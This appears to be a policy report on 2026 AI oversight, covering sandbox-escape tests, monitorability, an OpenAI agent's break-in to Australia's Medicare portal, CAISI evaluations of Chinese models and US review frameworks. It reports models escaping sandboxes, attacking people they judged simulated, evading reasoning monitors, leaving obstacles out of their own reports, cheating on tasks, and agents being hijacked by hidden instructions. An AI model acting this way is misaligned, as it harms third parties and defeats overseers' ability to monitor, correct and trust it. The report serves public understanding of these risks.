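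Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most of the tasks could not be completed within the rules. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

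The models' suspicion that they were being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from different tests, but it suggests that training changed something besides the models' ability to recognise when they are being tested.

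Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July test in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. The investigators reject the conclusion that the attacks were harmless role-play, because the model's justifications for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and because it frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an agent in real use can also mistake real people for simulated ones, and the people in AISI's test were real.

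Assessors can partly get round the problem by using evidence that doesn't come from staged tests. Anthropic, for example, also reviews records of the model's use inside the company and studies the model's internal workings. A government tester with a few weeks of access through an ordinary connection can do little of this. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluations of loss of control must be rigorous and hard to game.

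### Watching agents while they work

If tests before release reveal less than they used to, someone has to watch agents in use. The usual method is to have a second AI model, called a monitor, review the agent's actions and its written reasoning about what to do next, and stop the agent before it causes harm. AISI calls how well this works "monitorability". In May 2026 it published a report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate.

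By December, AISI had measurements as well as expert opinion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make agents monitorable in the institute's tests of unreleased models. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz adds that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

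AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), written for general readers, states that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot guarantee their systems will behave as intended.

Testers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test, whether it is sandbagging, and why it broke a rule. If that reasoning becomes a less reliable guide, finding few runs in which a model suspects a test or deceives will be weaker evidence that such behaviour is rare. It will also be harder to establish afterwards why an agent acted as it did.

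### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The clearest case of a government as the victim happened in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Then, early on June 19, eastern Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out this timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

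OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The government started a separate forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency.

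Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on September 23. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him calling it "obviously unacceptable". Albanese said the portal held nothing sensitive but stressed that it had refused the agent's requests and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The two assessments are compatible, because Marles was describing the damage and Albanese was objecting to the agent ignoring a refusal. Marles also described the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with its failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data.

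Albanese was angriest about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but didn't tell Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Government systems had also failed to detect the break-in, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

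The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI, and decided to move the portal's data to a newer, better-protected site. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the taskforce will also consider whether anyone broke the law and whether the law suits "an emerging AI capability". The second question is hard because computer-intrusion offences normally require a person who meant to gain access, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Ministers plan dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened their case for it.

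OpenAI found the breach during a review of its agents' past behaviour, which it began after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The cases show that such incidents happen in ordinary research work, but not how often. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but most of those runs probably never gave an agent a chance to break into anything, and the 19 cases include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. No outside body has checked how complete the list is.

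### Where the danger appears in policy

Britain now treats loss of control as a matter for the prime minister. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (November 29, 2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. AISI said "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI also called itself "highly uncertain" about the forecast. Its judgement of the threat goes beyond its test results, and its strongest claim is about a lack of evidence. Someone who expects safety techniques to improve along with the models could accept all of those results and still reject the forecast.

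Burnham accepted it and told a parliamentary committee the next day that humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he wants other countries to accept, including the ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, quick reporting of incidents, and independent checks on developers. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and hopes for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but none of this yet obliges developers to do anything.

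In the United States, the threshold in the June order is based only on hacking ability, but the Super Intelligence Force's review of incident reporting could cover cases like the Australian one.

Washington may have neglected the risk that AI agents act against instructions. A hacking score indicates how much damage an agent could do, but not how likely it is to do it. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos 5.2 is its most capable model for cybersecurity work but broke out of the weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. A threshold based on hacking alone would rank the newer model as more dangerous. A review before release may also come too late. The Medicare breach happened during an internal test, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports.

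The other reading is that security measures address much of the risk of disobedient agents without naming it. The Medicare portal was an old system with a flaw, and fixing the flaw would have kept out a human hacker as well as an agent. The June order's programme for finding and fixing software flaws therefore reduces both dangers. A hacking threshold is also a reasonable way to pick out the models whose disobedience would matter most, because an agent that can't break into anything can't do what OpenAI's did. AISI took a similar view of its own failure. It investigated why Mythos 5 misbehaved, but it also rebuilt its test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

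The second reading works well for break-ins but poorly for agents that already have authorized access. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. If an agent maintaining a hospital's software did that, there would be no intruder to detect and no flaw to repair, so defending the network to the standard of the June order would not reveal the omission. Faster incident reporting would help only if someone noticed the omission first.

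## How does Washington assess Chinese models?

CAISI tests American models with their developers' help, often before release. With Chinese models, it has usually waited for the developer to publish the weights, then run the model on its own servers. The Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including how far they repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and publish the results. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

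Officials test American models mostly to learn how people could misuse them. In its first reports on Chinese models, CAISI also examined whether the models were worse than American ones, how easily outsiders could subvert them, how they answered political questions and how many people used them. By the summer of 2026, it had dropped most of these questions and was testing Chinese models mainly for their potential use in hacking.

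### DeepSeek in September 2025

The first report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. The gap was much smaller in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

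The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

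CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test covers only one government's narratives, so it can't show which models are more politically biased overall. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that an American model, GPT-5 mini, matched DeepSeek's best model for 35% less.

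Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support a warning to companies that were about to build agents on those three models, but they provide little evidence about Chinese models in general. The cost finding soon became outdated.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. CAISI's own scores were more mixed. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but Kimi solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, which uses real software flaws, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. Kimi also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

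In CAISI's political test, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. CAISI also noted that few people had adopted the model, which had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own first month.

CAISI's next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. It left out political content, downloads and security. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, while DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to American models released two months earlier. V4 Pro scored 90% on a science test, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

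This time, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A House report of November 2026 gives a much larger gap, with American models costing up to 30 times as much per token. Both findings can be right, because CAISI compared models of similar ability and counted the whole cost of solving a task.

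### How CAISI calculates a lag in months

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. Item response theory estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time, from a record of who got what right. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

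CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To measure how far a model lags, CAISI finds an older American model with about the same ability and counts the months between the two releases. V4 Pro's nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

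CAISI's estimate depends on its choice of tests. CAISI gives each subject equal weight, and several of its mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private ones that developers could not have trained on, so its estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, though.

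A lag in months also measures how long ago American models reached the same level, so it doesn't show how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Despite the four-month lag in hacking, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, because American models had improved so much since Opus 4.6.

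### From weak products to dangerous ones

The table lists what CAISI covered in each report besides capability.

| Chinese model | Published | Estimated lag | Cost | Security or safeguards | Political content | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | none | no | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months | yes | no | no | no |
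| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months (4 in hacking) | no | yes | no | no |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | none | no | hacking only | no | no |

In the two July reports, CAISI mostly assessed how much an attacker could do with the models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where the model builds an attack without being told of a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop attempted attacks. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

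Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, objected to the loss of the political tests. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) noted that the administration's own Action Plan had called for them, and he asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. AP reported in November that CAISI had since stopped publishing its reports.

None of the five reports covers whether a Chinese model breaks rules on its own, though there is some reason to check. Khanna cites a researcher who said Kimi K3 escaped his test environment in August. Irregular told Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). CAISI has published little on this for American models either.

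### Did CAISI test both sides under equal conditions?

CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models was mostly fair on capability. As in the Kimi K3 comparison, CAISI ran the American models without their system-level filters and left the refusal training of both the American and Chinese models in place. It gave the models the same agent software and computing limits. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, and used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends.

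Testing models under the same computing limit can still understate what a cheap model can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long cyber-range run at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help most if failures were partly due to chance, and less if the model always got stuck at the same step.

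CAISI deliberately tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested the American models as customers get them, with filters, and the Chinese models as downloaded weights, without filters. It did not test Z.ai's own online service. This comparison is right for assessing criminal misuse, since a criminal won't add filters, but it makes GLM-5.2 look worse than it would be for a bank that runs it behind its own filters. A good refusal score for an open-weight model also offers little protection against a determined user, who can remove the refusals.

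The GLM-5.2 results also suggest that the poor security described in the DeepSeek report was a feature of particular DeepSeek models more than of Chinese models in general. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI designed for it, though not as long as the American closed models.

### Do outside evaluators agree?

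Chinese models have often fared better in commercial rankings of general ability than in CAISI's assessments. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2 Thinking second in the world in November 2025. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the firm placed Kimi K3 third in July 2026, but that newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September.

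Results on hacking depend on the length of the task. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In November the Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several test applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per flaw, against $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test included no Anthropic model, and the cost figures left out several parts of a full scan.

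Chinese models do worse when an attack takes many dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models scored 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests that may not have been equally hard. CAISI's view that Chinese models trail in hacking therefore holds up for whole attacks, but it holds up poorly for finding flaws, a skill defenders also pay for.

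Irregular also reviewed successful GLM-5.3 runs on a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of them, the model had used code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects all models' scores.

### The lag at the end of 2026

GLM-5.3 came out after CAISI's July reports. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, that every improvement came from further training, and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report with the Select Committee on China (2026) cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as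 Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in hacking. Irregular's result of 3 out of 13 is a reason for more caution, since building an exploit is only one stage of an attack.

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 23. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the new model kept 48 of the 57.5 points it could have gained over Kimi K3. Filtering the data therefore removed only a small part of the danger, which fits UK AISI's view that hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so users can now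 try to train the missing material back in.

K3.1 Pro is very close to the American models in general ability. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index in October. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in November. Estimates of the lag vary a lot. UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months covers hacking alone, while *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gave 3 to 12 months for Chinese AI overall. A single figure hides differences between subjects that are as large as the overall gap.

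### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, often with the reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than finding good methods by trial and error. Companies routinely distill their own models, and American agencies accept the technique as legitimate, but they object to Chinese companies using it on American models in secret and against the owners' terms.

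The White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over pools of paid accounts and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests came from. The agencies judged that the Chinese government likely knew about the extraction.

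OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because the companies hold the usage records, and the companies would gain from restrictions on cheaper Chinese rivals. Still, four competitors reporting the same thing is reasonable evidence that it happens. It is less clear how much of China's progress copying explains, since copying helps a follower stay close but doesn't easily account for a Chinese model that beats the American ones at finding flaws.

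DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that its base model had trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about Graphistry's suspicion that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

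The agencies advised American developers to watch for accounts that run around the clock, to share information about suspects, and to quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. Legitimate customers who were wrongly suspected would also get worse answers, without knowing why. The advisory fits the protective work that the June 5 memorandum had given the NSA.

### Chips and bans

American officials also want to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before that, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any.

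*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each new Chinese model arrives five months behind the American frontier, the best Chinese model would be 11 months behind just before the next release on a six-month schedule, and 17 months behind on a yearly one. This assumes that all Chinese developers slow down together and American developers don't. The rule could also make distillation more attractive because, as the agencies themselves complain, distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs.

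Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, months before CAISI tested it. The main fear then, as the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) put it, was that the app sent users' data to China. CAISI's tests of downloaded models don't address that fear, since a model running on an American server need not send anything to its developer. The Department of Homeland Security has since excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the House report of November 2026 recommends extending the restrictions to all Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

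The House committees now treat the popularity of Chinese models as a danger in itself. They compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which spread through rural American phone networks because it was cheap and cost billions to remove. The comparison has some force. In August 2026, 60% of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the committees' report "a bit handwavy" about what the models would do to the companies using them, and thinks the larger risk is that American developers can't compete on price. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes one security standard for all models, American or foreign, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing.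 That prediction seems less certain after GLM-5.2's results against hijacking, and a common standard would be a way to test it.

China's foreign ministry responded to the first DeepSeek bans in February 2025 by denying that China makes companies collect or store data illegally and accusing other governments of politicising trade and technology. Chinese commentators have likewise treated the later reports as political. When Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published a translation of *Red Lines* in September 2026, the editors' introduction called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and said its talk of security threats was a way of lobbying to suppress China.

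## How does the United States choose which new models to review before release?

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model as soon as the developer publishes it, but it can test an American model still in development only if the company provides it. The government therefore has to decide which models to ask for. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who chooses models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers may let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before any outside organisation gets them.

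### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to set up the procedure. The text that the White House posted comes down to five steps:

1. Officials build and maintain a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
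3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.
5. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

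Participation is voluntary for developers. The section's final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes them as the 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If a developer finishes a model on March 1 and gives the government the full 30 days, the partners get it on March 31. If they then need six weeks to repair the flaws they find, the public gets it in the middle of May. The order also doesn't say how officials should judge a model in step 3, before they have formal access to it, or whether that time counts towards the 30 days.

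### Ninety days, thirty days or fourteen

In early May, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review, prompted by Claude Mythos Preview. By May 21, when Trump was due to sign an order, the draft made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, had raised concerns. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, the order Trump signed twelve days later cut the limit to 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The other notable change was that the Commerce Department's advice had to go through the secretary, whereas the draft had gone straight to the director of NIST.

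Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". He seems right about the structure, but the shorter window was a bigger concession than it sounds. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Mythos 5 in June, before a 90-day review of the first model would have ended.

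Thirty days is probably enough for the tests the order calls for, because GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on the Zero Energy network took about 15 hours and testers can run many attempts at once. But thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', in which novices worked for eight weeks. If officials later added biology to the threshold, they would have to rely on question sets or on trials the developer had already run.

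### Who does the testing

CAISI looked like the obvious body to run the reviews, but it had poor standing in the White House. By May 5 it had testing agreements with five major developers, and some of those relationships dated from the Biden administration. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became its director but lost the job four days later, and Chris Fall took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the post, and White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

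The order weakened CAISI's position further. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted, through the commerce secretary. Days after the signing, officials including Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. This comes from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The June 5 memorandum left the centre out of its section on AI threats.

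The same report describes what each side wanted. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and the order was a win for them. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had created a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Sacks was less concerned with who did the testing and warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment. OpenAI wanted to preserve CAISI's power. The White House denied that there was a contest, and a spokeswoman said the whole administration was "working closely together".

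OpenAI had a practical reason for its position, since it already knew CAISI's staff and methods. It had called for more money and responsibility for the centre in a policy blueprint published on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint relies on tests that don't exist yet and leaves CAISI to create them. CAISI's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft, which supports this objection. The NSA may be further ahead with its tests of hacking, but they are classified, so nobody outside can tell.

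CAISI has only partly resumed publishing its evaluations. In July, a few weeks after the order to stop, it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, jointly with UK AISI, one of Kimi K3. Both assessed Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. In November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. NIST still publishes guidance on how to test models, but the guidance doesn't include test results. This pattern would make sense if officials objected mainly to publishing findings about American products, though none has given that reason.

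The new tester, the NSA, has people who break into well-defended networks for a living, so they should be good judges of whether a model could do the same. But CAISI, the previous tester, was a civilian body that could share its findings with researchers, which made its mistakes easier to catch. For example, because CAISI had named most of the benchmarks it used, outsiders could point out that its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro depended on which ones it chose.

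### The framework of August 2026

Officials met the August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework for voluntary review was final and that companies would hear about it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

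The distinction matters in court because American agencies can withhold classified documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but need another exemption, such as those for internal deliberations and trade secrets, to withhold unclassified ones. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to obtain the framework under the Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A separate letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology and supported by both left and right, asked the government to "share the parameters" of the review.

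Some of the contents have come out through the press:

- The review covers only the top models from American developers and exempts cheaper ones, according to people who spoke to Politico. The White House told developers separately that it would exclude open-weight models.
- Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who takes part or what the reviewers find, CBS News reported on September 10, when the framework was still unpublished.
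- Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra.
- About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models by early August. The government has not published its criteria for choosing them.

The exemption for open-weight models makes the review easier to run but leaves a gap. If the lag of open-weight models in hacking ability stays within UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, a model that would have crossed the NSA's threshold in June could have an open-weight equal by the new year, and the government would neither require nor offer a review of it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to companies, which put them in a poor position to object.

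### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump signed a second arrangement with the industry, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. At the event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

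According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and keeps them from accidentally breaking into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed. An external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which might later become law.

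The Accord goes further than the June order in covering biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and in addressing models that break into systems without being told to, as OpenAI's agents had done in Australia. But the government has no role in any of the four layers. A company hires its own auditor, the report goes to its own board, and the commitments don't include holding back a model that does badly. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The law firm saw it as a step in the opposite direction from the June order.

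Whether the Accord changes anything will depend on the auditors. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that as models become more powerful, "it's harder to conduct oversight of them" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer.

### Is the secrecy justified?

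The case for classifying the benchmark is fairly strong. Published tasks would end up in training data, making scores much less meaningful. Publishing a detailed threshold might also reveal to a hostile developer which abilities the NSA finds hardest to defend against. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* sharply criticizes the framework but accepts that the government shouldn't publish anything that would help someone mount an attack.

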